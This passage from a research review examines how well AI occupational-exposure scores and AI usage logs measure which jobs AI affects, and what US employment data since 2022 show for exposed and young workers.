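Even stable scores could measure the wrong thing. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, July 2026) compared GPT-4's scores with older measures of how much cognitive and manual ability each of 773 occupations requires. The scores correlated at 0.70 with the cognitive index and −0.83 with the manual one. The ability-based AIOE index was even closer to these older measures, and it correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's scores. Rai argues that both AI indices are largely measures of cognitive work relabeled as AI exposure.

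Some overlap is inevitable because language models work with text, so any good measure of what they can do should rate office jobs above roofing. A correlation of 0.70 still leaves about half of the variation unexplained. In a similar check, Eloundou and colleagues had found that earlier exposure measures, together with wages, explained 60–72% of the variation in their scores, which they took as a sign that the scores contained new information.

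The overlap matters more when researchers use the scores to explain wages or employment. Rai found that exposed occupations tend to pay more, but that among occupations with similar cognitive content, the exposed ones pay less. The wages of exposed and unexposed jobs are also known to have started diverging before ChatGPT, but this divergence almost disappeared after the same adjustment. Employment studies face the same problem. If office hiring fell for an unrelated reason, such as higher interest rates, exposed occupations would do worse than others, and researchers who didn't control for cognitive content could mistakenly attribute the difference to AI.

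Webb's patent-based scores did not have this problem and had almost no correlation with GPT-4's (−0.03). Rai doesn't present them as a better measure, since nobody has shown that they capture AI exposure either.

### How the scores spread

*AI Exposure Scores*, by researchers at the AI company Cohere, traces how studies from 2024 to 2026 reused the 2023 scores. According to the paper, these studies often omitted the limits stated in "GPTs are GPTs", and policy research kept using the old scores while newer methods stayed mostly within the research community.

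The most obvious problem with the scores is their age. The best models in 2026 scored 26% higher than GPT-4 on one index of AI performance. That percentage is hard to interpret, but the change is easier to see in the rubric. In 2023, a task that involved looking up current facts or summarizing a long document got only half credit, because someone would have had to build extra software. Ordinary chatbots now do both, and an agent that can use a browser can also book a restaurant table.

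The 2023 scores may still rank occupations fairly well, since roofers, for instance, are still less exposed than translators. But a study that uses the scores' absolute levels, for example to estimate how many workers are highly exposed, relies on a 2023 judgment about what software existed.

The scores are also assigned to occupations on the American list. To use them elsewhere, researchers need a crosswalk, a table that matches one country's occupations to another's. A Danish study of chatbot adoption could include only occupations with a clean match. A British study matched American scores to UK occupations, which assumes that jobs with similar titles involve the same tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) avoids this assumption by applying an adapted version of the rubric to a survey in which British workers describe their own tasks, so two people in the same occupation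 can get different scores.

Even in the US, the scores are only a rough guide to which workers use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found in a nationally representative survey that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the differences in use between occupations and tasks. In most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it.

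### Scoring tasks from evidence

Mouchel's team at MIT has tried to fix the scores twice in 2026. In May, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argued that a model shouldn't have to score a task from memory. They collected more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. For each of the 18,796 tasks in a recent O\*NET release, they retrieved the most relevant passages and gave them to three open-weight models, along with O\*NET's survey data on the task's occupation, such as how much face-to-face contact it involves. They also revised the rubric to describe a 2026 agent instead of a text-only model.

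Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed the labels of more than 20% of tasks without the evidence and less than 1.6% with it. The evidence also moved the scores closer to records of what people use Claude for.

It was harder to show that the new labels were better. The team asked five people to choose between the labels for 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed. The majority preferred the evidence-based label for 70% of the tasks and the other label for 24%. But the five were the authors and members of their research group, and they agreed with each other only moderately. By November the same researchers had decided that their own similar preference tests, on hand-picked tasks, did not count as evidence.

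The November paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, is a more careful attempt. Mouchel and colleagues ran each of their seven models with and without the extra context. This time the context also included an instruction to split every task into parts and base the label on the part that takes the most time. They then combined the seven scores both by simple averaging and by calibration, which means choosing the weights that bring the combined score closest to recorded Claude use.

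One test of each version is how often it gives a higher score to a task that people use Claude for than to one they don't. Chance would give 50%. The 2023 scores got 77% and the new versions 79–82%, though part of that gain came from the new scores having finer gradations. The difference was larger among tasks that the 2023 scores rate as exposed, where the old scores got 54% and the new ones 64–67%. So GPT-4's labels were fairly good at excluding tasks, but were little help in predicting which of the remaining ones people would use AI for.

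The added context mainly changed the level of the scores. It did little to improve the ranking, and by some measures made it worse. With simple averaging, the number of US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5 fell from 69 million without context to 39 million with it. Mouchel and colleagues tested the articles, survey data and instructions together, so they can't tell which made the difference.

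Some scores changed greatly between the 2023 version and the calibrated one. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. Court reporters work live in a courtroom, and their drop shows how a rater who sees little of the setting can misjudge an occupation from a list of typing and transcription tasks.

Calibration favors whichever model gives the lowest scores, because about 92% of tasks have no recorded Claude use, and one model ended up with half the total weight. The calibrated scores also reflect who uses Claude. In the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7% under the 2023 scores to 0.5% under the calibrated ones, while in the highest-paid fifth it rose from 34% to 38%. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the uncalibrated version to anyone who wants to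 describe what AI can do. Of the tasks in the calibration data that people do use Claude for, the calibrated version rated nearly a quarter as unexposed.

GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in the group that needs extra software or images, while the new models put only 12–24% there when they had the context. The number of highly exposed workers in the new index therefore depends less on how much credit such tasks get:

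| Credit for tasks that need extra software or images | 2023 scores | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| One quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| One half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

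The figures are numbers of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, and both new columns are for the versions with context. The choice of credit changes the total more than 13-fold under the 2023 scores and 3.5-fold under the uncalibrated index. That is an improvement, but the range is still very wide for a program that has to decide who gets retraining.

### What re-scoring can and cannot fix

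Re-scoring can fix the faults that come from scoring tasks only once, with a single model. The November index is cheap enough to run on a schedule, and it keeps old versions so that anyone can see what changed. It uses seven models instead of one, and each gives a reason for its label that others can check. Weighting tasks by O\*NET's survey data on how often workers do them should also help with cases like the barber's.

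Better scoring could still address some remaining problems. Workers in these jobs have not checked the new labels. The seven models are fairly small, so they may underestimate what much larger systems can do. Most of the articles they read are about office work, so a physical job may score low only because journalists haven't written about it. Rai's objection probably applies as well, since the index still depends on judgments about which tasks suit AI, and it shifts exposure further toward highly paid work with documents.

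Other faults come from the task list and would remain even if the raters were perfect. The rubric treats every task separately, so it can't count the time agents save on handoffs between tasks. Supervisors, whose scores varied so much between models, spend much of their time on work that task statements hardly describe, such as judging people and settling problems as they come up, and more news articles won't supply the missing descriptions.

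The list also limits whom the index can cover. O\*NET has no separate occupation for the many people, often in poorer countries, who now label and check data for AI companies, so the November index will have no score for their work even if it is updated every month.

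## Scores built from records of AI use

AI companies keep records of what people ask their systems to do, and several have matched those records to O\*NET. The resulting scores measure observed exposure, so they depend less on guesses about what AI could do. If many people use AI to correct errors in software, it is helping with that task, regardless of how a rater scored the task in 2023. Companies can also collect these records far faster than O\*NET can survey workers. But converting conversations into a score for each occupation requires many decisions, and some of them also rely on such guesses.

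### Anthropic's observed exposure

At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built a score from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular release of statistics on how people use Claude. They used data from August and November 2025. These cover conversations on the Claude website and traffic through the API, the connection that lets a business's own software send requests to Claude. An automatic classifier compares each conversation with O\*NET's task descriptions and assigns it to the nearest one. Massenkoff and McCrory then go through four steps:

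1. They keep only the tasks that the 2023 scores from "GPTs are GPTs" rate as exposed, either directly or with added software.
2. They count how often people use Claude for each task at work. If several O\*NET tasks are nearly identical, they split the count between them. A task that reaches a minimum count is "covered".
3. They give a covered task full weight if Claude does it with little human input, and half weight if people work on it together with Claude.
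4. They average the results over each occupation's tasks, weighted by the share of working time that each task takes.

Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the day on a task that people hand over to Claude completely, 30% on a task that people do together with Claude, and 20% in meetings. The clerk's score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

In Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure, computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, scored zero. Computer and mathematical occupations scored 33%, compared with 94% under the 2023 scores. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. For example, the 2023 scores rate authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but they never saw Claude do it, perhaps because of legal limits or the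 need for special software.

Part of that gap comes from the method. The first step limits observed exposure to what raters thought feasible in early 2023. If people start using Claude for a task the raters ruled out, the task's score stays at zero until someone updates the ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* points out that the measure "is not simply observed adoption".

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgment, including how much use is enough and how much extra weight to give automation. The ranking of occupations barely changed when they tried other choices, which is reassuring for studies that only compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones. But a stable ranking does not validate the exposure levels. For example, the finding that 30% of workers have no exposure depends directly on the minimum count of uses.

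The weight on automation also makes the score sensitive to changes in Anthropic's products. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the automated share of conversations on the Claude website rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. They suggest that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over. An occupation's score could therefore fall even as Claude gets better at that occupation's tasks.

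*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that 85% of O\*NET tasks had no Claude queries in August 2025. Mouchel and colleagues suggest that use of AI for a task may be low because AI doesn't suit the task, workers are slow to adopt it, or they use another company's system. The careers paper rejects an occupation's share of Claude queries as a measure of what AI could do in the job. It instead converts usage into exposure by assuming that the most heavily used 5% of tasks are 80% automatable, the next 5% are 70% automatable, and the 5% after that are 60% automatable. It then lowers the figure to 40% for 223 tasks on which people mostly work together with Claude. The usage records do not show that these percentages are correct.

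### Microsoft's applicability score

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft analyzed 200,000 conversations that Americans had in 2024 with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot. They separated the user's goal from the AI's action. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train someone to use equipment. In 40% of conversations, the goals and the actions had no work activity in common.

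They also matched conversations to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities instead of its roughly 18,000 tasks. More than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks, and a request to fix some code doesn't show which of these occupations the user has. A single intermediate activity covers all programming. One conversation can match several activities, or none, and every occupation that does an activity gets credit for it.

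An occupation's AI applicability score, calculated once for user goals and once for AI actions and then averaged, is

$$a_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij} \; \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005] \; c_j \, s_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of activity $j$ in occupation $i$, and $f_j$ is the activity's share of all Copilot activity. The term in bold equals 1 if that share is at least 0.05% and 0 otherwise. The completion rate $c_j$ is the fraction of conversations in which the AI finished what the user asked for, as judged by another AI model. The scope $s_j$ is the fraction in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. For example, editing a whole report would count toward the scope of editing, but explaining what a mitochondrion does would not count toward the scope of biological research, because it is a tiny part of that work. If an activity makes up 40% of a job, meets the threshold,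 and has a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, it adds $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.16$ to the score.

The score from Tomlinson and colleagues fixes two weaknesses in Anthropic's measure, since it doesn't use the 2023 ratings and accounts for whether the AI succeeded. It still has a sharp threshold, so an activity with a 0.049% share counts for nothing. They chose 0.05% because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their activities covered. They show that changing the threshold greatly changes the share of workers with a given amount of exposure but has little effect on the ranking of occupations, and they recommend using the scores only for comparisons. They also decline to say whether AI automates or augments work, because that depends on what employers do next.

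### How much the 97% match shows

Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of the tasks they observed fall into categories that the 2023 scores rate as feasible. This gives the scores some support, because if the 2023 raters had badly underestimated chatbots, people would by now be using Claude for many tasks that the raters had ruled out.

But the 97% is a share of Claude use, not of distinct tasks. Tasks that a language model can speed up alone account for 68% of use, tasks that need added software for about 29%, and tasks rated unexposed for 3%. Because the figure is weighted by use, a few popular tasks account for much of it. Correcting software errors, for example, made up 6% of conversations on the Claude website in November 2025 and a tenth of API traffic. The baseline was also high, since GPT-4's 2023 labels put more than half of all O\*NET tasks in the two feasible categories.

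The match shows that people seldom use Claude for tasks with low ratings, but not that they use it for tasks with high ones. Mouchel and colleagues tested this second part and found that, among tasks rated exposed, the 2023 scores were barely better than chance at identifying the ones people use Claude for.

The classifier causes a deeper problem because it assigns each conversation to the nearest existing task, so no use of Claude can be recorded as falling outside the list. Suppose a shop owner asks Claude to read ten years of customer reviews and find every complaint about packaging. Perhaps nobody has ever been employed to do this, but the classifier would probably file the conversation under a task that market research analysts do. The conversation would then count as evidence that AI does analysts' listed work and that this work was correctly rated as exposed.

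Classifiers also seem to assign too many conversations to the kinds of task that raters consider exposed. Bick and colleagues compared their national survey with published task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. They attribute much of the disagreement to classifiers that use the text of a chat without knowing the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as drafting a contract. The ten most common activities make up 46–61% of use in the chat data, but only 22% in the survey. These catch-all activities mostly involve text and information, which language models handle well, so assigning conversations to them probably makes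 the chat data agree more closely with the 2023 scores.

Microsoft's method allows a conversation to match no work activity. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 105,000 conversations with M365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The paper divides each conversation equally among the activities it matches, so the shares should add up to the number of conversations with a match. For user goals, they add up to only about 70,000, so about a third of the conversations seem to have matched no work activity, or only activities too rare to pass the paper's threshold. Some of these were personal, but Microsoft estimates that personal use is only about 10% of the total. Nobody has published a breakdown of the rest, which may include work that O\*NET doesn't list.

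Tomlinson and colleagues' measure does not use the 2023 scores, so it provides a more independent check on them. The two correlate at 0.73 across occupations and at 0.91 across broad occupation groups. However, GPT-4's scores matched Rai's older index of cognitive work almost as closely. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers and found that the various exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations. Clerical jobs had high scores but relatively little use, possibly because of privacy rules and workers' more limited technical skills.

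### Who uses the platforms

Claude users are not a random sample of workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much this affects employment research. They ran the same difference-in-differences study of employment before and after 2022 with ten versions of the exposure score, changing only the source of the usage data. The study used 13.1 million observations of American workers from 2015 to 2024. The scores drew on successive releases of Claude data, for consumers and for business API customers, and on Microsoft Copilot data.

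The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude and 0.22 points using the latest. The consumer and business data gave effects in opposite directions in every release that included both, even though they came from the same company and went through the same classifier.

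Yin and Ogut explain this with a ratio:

$$\psi_{o,p} = \frac{f_p(o)}{f(o)}$$

The ratio is occupation $o$'s share of the conversations on platform $p$ divided by its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, so their ratio is about 9 for consumers and 15 for businesses. Food preparation workers, with 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations, have a ratio of 0.08. More data from the same platform would not correct this imbalance, because the extra conversations would come from the same kinds of people.

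They then divided each score by this ratio to make the platform's users resemble the workforce. The estimated employment effect shrank by 93% with the Anthropic data, making it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% with Copilot, whose users are closer to the workforce as a whole. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining program, a ranking based on raw platform data would send 39% of the money to occupations that the adjusted ranking does not identify as exposed.

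These results are a good reason not to treat a usage score as a fixed property of an occupation, but the exact figures may not carry over to the published scores. Yin and Ogut describe Massenkoff and McCrory's measure as the 2023 ratings weighted by each occupation's share of conversations. The published version uses a minimum count instead, so once a programming task has passed it, more programming conversations have no effect. The platform's mix of users still affects which tasks pass, particularly in occupations whose workers rarely use Claude, but probably less than one would expect from the 1.9.

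The correction may also remove too much. Cooks are rare on Claude partly because of who subscribes and partly because Claude can't do much for them, and dividing by the ratio removes both effects. Yin and Ogut allow for some of this by treating the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the two ends of a range. That range is valid only if the selection of tasks within occupations works in the same direction as the selection of occupations, which no current data can confirm. The change from consumer to business data may also reflect a real difference in how people use AI, since API traffic, unlike chat, is mostly automated.

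Yin and Ogut want researchers to keep using the logs, which offer detail about active users that no survey can match. But they worry that logs are more informative about augmentation than about substitution, because a worker whom a company replaces with software stops sending messages.

Records from workplace products avoid some of this selection. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82–89% of M365 Copilot chat use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. But the users are still people with office software, and only 169 of O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities appeared often enough to count. Almost half of consulting employees' activities were absent.

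### Guessing a worker's job from a message

Yin and Ogut's ratio shares a weakness with most research on usage logs. The occupation in the numerator comes from the task in the conversation, because the platform usually doesn't know what the user does for a living. For example, a florist who asks Claude to fix the shop's website counts as a web developer.

OpenAI has data on how often people use ChatGPT for work outside their own occupation. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) took a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from Americans who had given their department or role when they signed up for a business account. The users worked in customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing or sales. A model matched each message to an O\*NET detailed work activity, and Chin and Richmond checked whether that activity belonged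 to the sender's occupation.

| Type of message | Share of all work messages | Share without generic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as writing emails | 61.5% | – |
| Tasks of the sender's own occupation | 21.8% | 56.5% |
| Tasks of another occupation | 16.8% | 43.5% |

The share of ChatGPT messages that concern another occupation's work is 16.8% when generic tasks are counted and 43.5% when they are excluded. Both figures are correct, but OpenAI's headline uses the larger one, which leaves out most of what people do with ChatGPT. The share varies widely between groups. Without generic tasks, it was 77% for customer experience staff and 75% for designers. Much of this work was marketing, most often requests for promotional materials such as ads and flyers, or engineering, where troubleshooting computers was common.

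The results suggest that a person's job is hard to infer from a message. Only about a fifth of the messages contained a task that pointed to the sender's own occupation, and nearly as many pointed to the wrong one. Anthropic's records suggest the same thing. In spring 2026 the company surveyed Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude mostly for things other than managing.

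The OpenAI figures cover only eight groups of office jobs, come from a sample that doesn't represent the workforce, and count messages rather than hours of work. A task counts as the sender's own if its description is similar enough to one on the occupation's list, so the results depend on where Chin and Richmond set the cutoff. They have no data from before ChatGPT, so they can't tell whether AI led people to take on tasks outside their occupation or whether O\*NET's job descriptions were always too narrow. People in small workplaces, who probably always did a wider range of tasks, sent a somewhat larger share of messages about such tasks. Among people with typical message volumes, the share was 18.9% in accounts with two to five users and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred. Whatever the cause, inferring a person's job from these tasks gives the wrong answer.

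Crediting the florist's conversation to web developers is a mistake if the score is meant to measure which workers use AI, but it could be right if the score is meant to measure whose work AI might replace, because a web developer loses business when the florist fixes the site. Tomlinson and colleagues make a similar argument for counting AI actions, which may stand in for work that a third party would have done. But if the score is meant to measure replacement, the weights in Anthropic's measure look odd. If the florist and Claude go back and forth for an hour, the conversation counts as augmentation and gets half weight, even though the developer has lost the whole task.

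Chin and Richmond conclude that measures based only on existing job descriptions will gradually diverge from how people actually divide up work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea that its product broadens what people can do, but the warning also applies to its own method, because Chin and Richmond measure the crossings against O\*NET's list.

### What workers report

The Anthropic survey also asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, on a five-point scale from "almost none" to "nearly all". In the linked sample of about 9,700 people, those in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to report higher shares, which is some evidence that the logs pick up real differences between jobs. But the reported shares were consistently higher than observed exposure, and lower than theoretical exposure.

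Anthropic suggests two reasons for the first gap. Not everyone does every task listed for their occupation, and the survey mostly reached people who use AI a lot. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, and only 12% were women. A third likely reason is that the logs cover only Claude use, while respondents may also use other companies' systems.

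Anthropic takes the gap to mean that respondents use AI for more than the company recognizes. That doesn't quite follow, because respondents were asked what AI could do, not what they use it for. Someone may believe that AI could write all their reports and still write them without it. The answers varied with the person as well as the job. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year, often because they thought AI lacked the judgment and sense of context that their work needs. People who hand whole tasks over to Claude gave a higher share, either because they have seen what it can do or because they trusted it to begin with.

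Almost six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do more of their work within a year, and over a third expected it to handle most or nearly all of their work. The expected increase was about the same regardless of the occupation's current score. If they are right, today's scores may help identify who is exposed now but do very little to predict where exposure will grow fastest.

The survey by Bick and colleagues represents the workforce better than logs do because it includes people who don't use AI. In each wave since August 2025, about 5,000 adults have reported their job, which of its ten most important O\*NET activities they do, and which of those they use generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one out of six occupations and doesn't reach 70% for any activity. Exposure scores and logs show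 almost none of this variation between people with the same job. But respondents could choose only from activities that O\*NET already lists, so the survey is no better than the logs at detecting new work.

### From tasks to outputs

By mid-2026, the logs had become harder to interpret. A year earlier, most Claude use was conversation, but much of it now consists of long jobs given to Claude Code, a programming agent, or Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 report that chat transcripts no longer fully show how people use AI. The median blog post written in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of conversation, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

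Anthropic responded by adding a classifier that labels what each conversation produces, using more than 30 categories such as documents, apps, translations and recipes. It found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). A list of outputs suits agents better than a list of tasks, because someone can recognize a finished website without knowing which steps the agent took or whose job it used to be. The list can also include things that nobody was paid to make before.

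The drawback is that an output doesn't belong to any occupation. Plans and strategies, for example, were 44% work-related and 49% personal, and the personal ones included travel itineraries and workout schedules. To relate outputs to wages, Anthropic still had to match each conversation to an O\*NET task and then to the occupation that typically does it. The company also expects AI systems to interact more with each other, perhaps in ways that simple classifiers can't interpret.

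## What the scores have shown about employment since 2022

If exposure scores are useful for forecasting, employment in high-scoring occupations should have changed differently from employment elsewhere since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers in several countries have checked, and most find that employment in exposed occupations as a whole has held up. They disagree about whether employment among young people in those occupations has suffered, and whether AI is the reason.

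### What can look like an AI effect

Most of these studies use some version of a difference-in-differences design, comparing how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after late 2022. The less exposed occupations show what would have happened to the more exposed ones without AI, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently.

That condition is hard to meet, because exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, and other changes have affected office work since 2020. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may have hurt beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates. A US tax change in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately. Any of these could have reduced hiring in exposed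 occupations more than in others.

Researchers usually check whether employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before late 2022. They can also add controls, which in effect limit the comparison to occupations with, for example, similar sensitivity to interest rates. Neither method helps much if something else began affecting the same occupations at about the time ChatGPT was released.

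The design also measures only relative changes. If a graduate who would have become a bookkeeper takes a warehouse job instead, exposed employment falls by one and the comparison group grows by one, which widens the gap between them by two even though total employment hasn't changed. If AI instead reduced hiring equally in every occupation, the gap would be zero.

### Young workers in US payroll data

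*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of an effect, using payroll records from ADP. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five exposure groups using GPT-4's $\beta$ scores from 2023.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no widespread job losses from AI. Among workers aged 22–25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares these two changes:

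$$\frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} - 1 \approx -0.19$$

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

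Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. This is a problem for forecasting with an index, because a 24-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation get the same score.

The gap seems to come from hiring. Since 2022, employers have hired fewer people, but they have also lost or dismissed fewer. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas layoffs would have raised separations in exposed occupations relative to others.

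The gap has also grown, from 15% in data through July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study put the decline at 13% and then 16%, but those figures aren't comparable with the 19% because they came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasize the simpler raw comparison, and report that the firm-adjusted estimates changed more than the raw ones when they improved how they match job codes.

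They also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to test whether the kind of AI use matters. For workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of additional automation in an occupation. Augmentation had no significant relationship with young workers' employment, and for workers aged 41–49 it was associated with slightly higher employment. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI itself is involved, since interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it. But the labels come from one company's users, and any score built from a platform's records depends on who uses that platform.

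### How well the 19% holds up

The result holds up under several checks. Dropping technology firms or computer occupations changes it little. In a regression comparing the most and least exposed groups, the gap for young workers is 17.9 percentage points without controls, 17.8 after controlling for interest-rate sensitivity and 15.2 after controlling for remote work. Using any of five other exposure scores also shows a fall of 10–13% in the most exposed group.

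Controlling for the share of workers with a college degree halves the gap, to 9.1 points, and leaves it only marginally significant. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the same control reduces the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. No occupation in the least exposed group has a college share above 35%, so there are few jobs with similar education levels to compare.

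Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of the real effect. If something else has hurt new graduates, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is closer to the truth. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed also shrank while the least exposed grew, which supports the AI explanation.

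The trend before ChatGPT is another concern. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. If the decline were simply a return to normal, it would have ended in late 2022. This doesn't rule out slower changes, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues name remote work and pandemic schooling as plausible contributors.

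A general hiring freeze could produce a similar gap without AI. Workers leave the 22–25 age group after four years, so employers have to keep hiring to maintain its size. Exposed jobs more often require a degree and hire a larger share of their beginners at 22 or later, so a freeze would shrink their young workforce faster. The researchers respond that the same divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the younger sample is small and noisy.

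The sample itself is also unusual. It has too many large employers, too many manufacturers and too many exposed occupations compared with the whole economy, and very few firms with under ten employees. If graduates who used to join large companies now join start-ups, the ADP data would show a loss where there was only a move. To check, the researchers compared their results with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large Census Bureau household survey, for 2022–2024:

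| Gap between the most and least exposed young workers | ADP payrolls | ACS survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The overall ACS gap is indistinguishable from zero. The ACS and ADP data agree closely about offices and disagree mostly about schools, hospitals and government, where the ACS shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in unexposed ones. Some of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the 2024 survey. Without weights, the overall ACS gap is −4.7 points, still far smaller than ADP's. The evidence for a decline in white-collar industries is fairly good, but applying the 19% figure to all young American workers would be a mistake.

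### Unemployment, new jobs and the mix of occupations

Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment instead, because a fall in hiring in one occupation may be offset by more openings in a related one. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30% who have none. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT came out.

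Their test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would pick up a recession confined to white-collar work that doubled unemployment in the most exposed group from 3% to 6%. It might miss a loss of entry-level jobs. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even if everyone missing from the exposed jobs had become unemployed, unemployment in those occupations would rise by roughly 2 points at most. Many of these young people would not be counted in those occupations, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation and a new graduate may not have one.

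Massenkoff and McCrory measured how often people aged 22–25 start new jobs. About 2% a month start jobs in unexposed occupations, and that rate has been stable. In the most exposed occupations, the rate has fallen by about half a percentage point, and since ChatGPT's release it has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The 14% estimate is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such decline. The result supports the ADP finding because it uses different data and a different kind of exposure score. The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken other ones or gone back to school.

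Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) measured how fast the mix of occupations is changing. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in vulnerable occupations should be falling. The report found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had started before AI came into wide use. Measures of exposure, automation and augmentation were unrelated to changes in employment or unemployment.

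The Yale team reached much the same conclusion in 2026, finding no major AI-driven unemployment and an impact similar to that of the internet's early days, as Kelly (2026) reports in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact*. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the time that people from highly exposed jobs spend unemployed has also stayed stable. These results are evidence against a sudden upheaval, but they provide little evidence about beginners, because a measure of the whole workforce would hardly change if employers stopped hiring a few hundred thousand graduates into exposed occupations.

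### Slower growth that began before ChatGPT

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of work that exposure scores combine. Execution means producing something, such as code or a draft report, and evaluation means judging whether it is right. Programmers mostly execute, while financial examiners mostly evaluate. Gan had a language model rate all 19,265 O\*NET tasks on a scale between the two. For a sample of 200 tasks, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the average ratings of four people. The people differed from each other by about 24 points out of 100, so the scale is fairly rough.

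Gan used government employment figures for 323 groups of white-collar occupations to measure how growth varied with the execution share and with the 2023 exposure scores. The table shows how much more slowly an occupation grew each year if its score was 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Each estimate controls for the other score and for how routine the work is.

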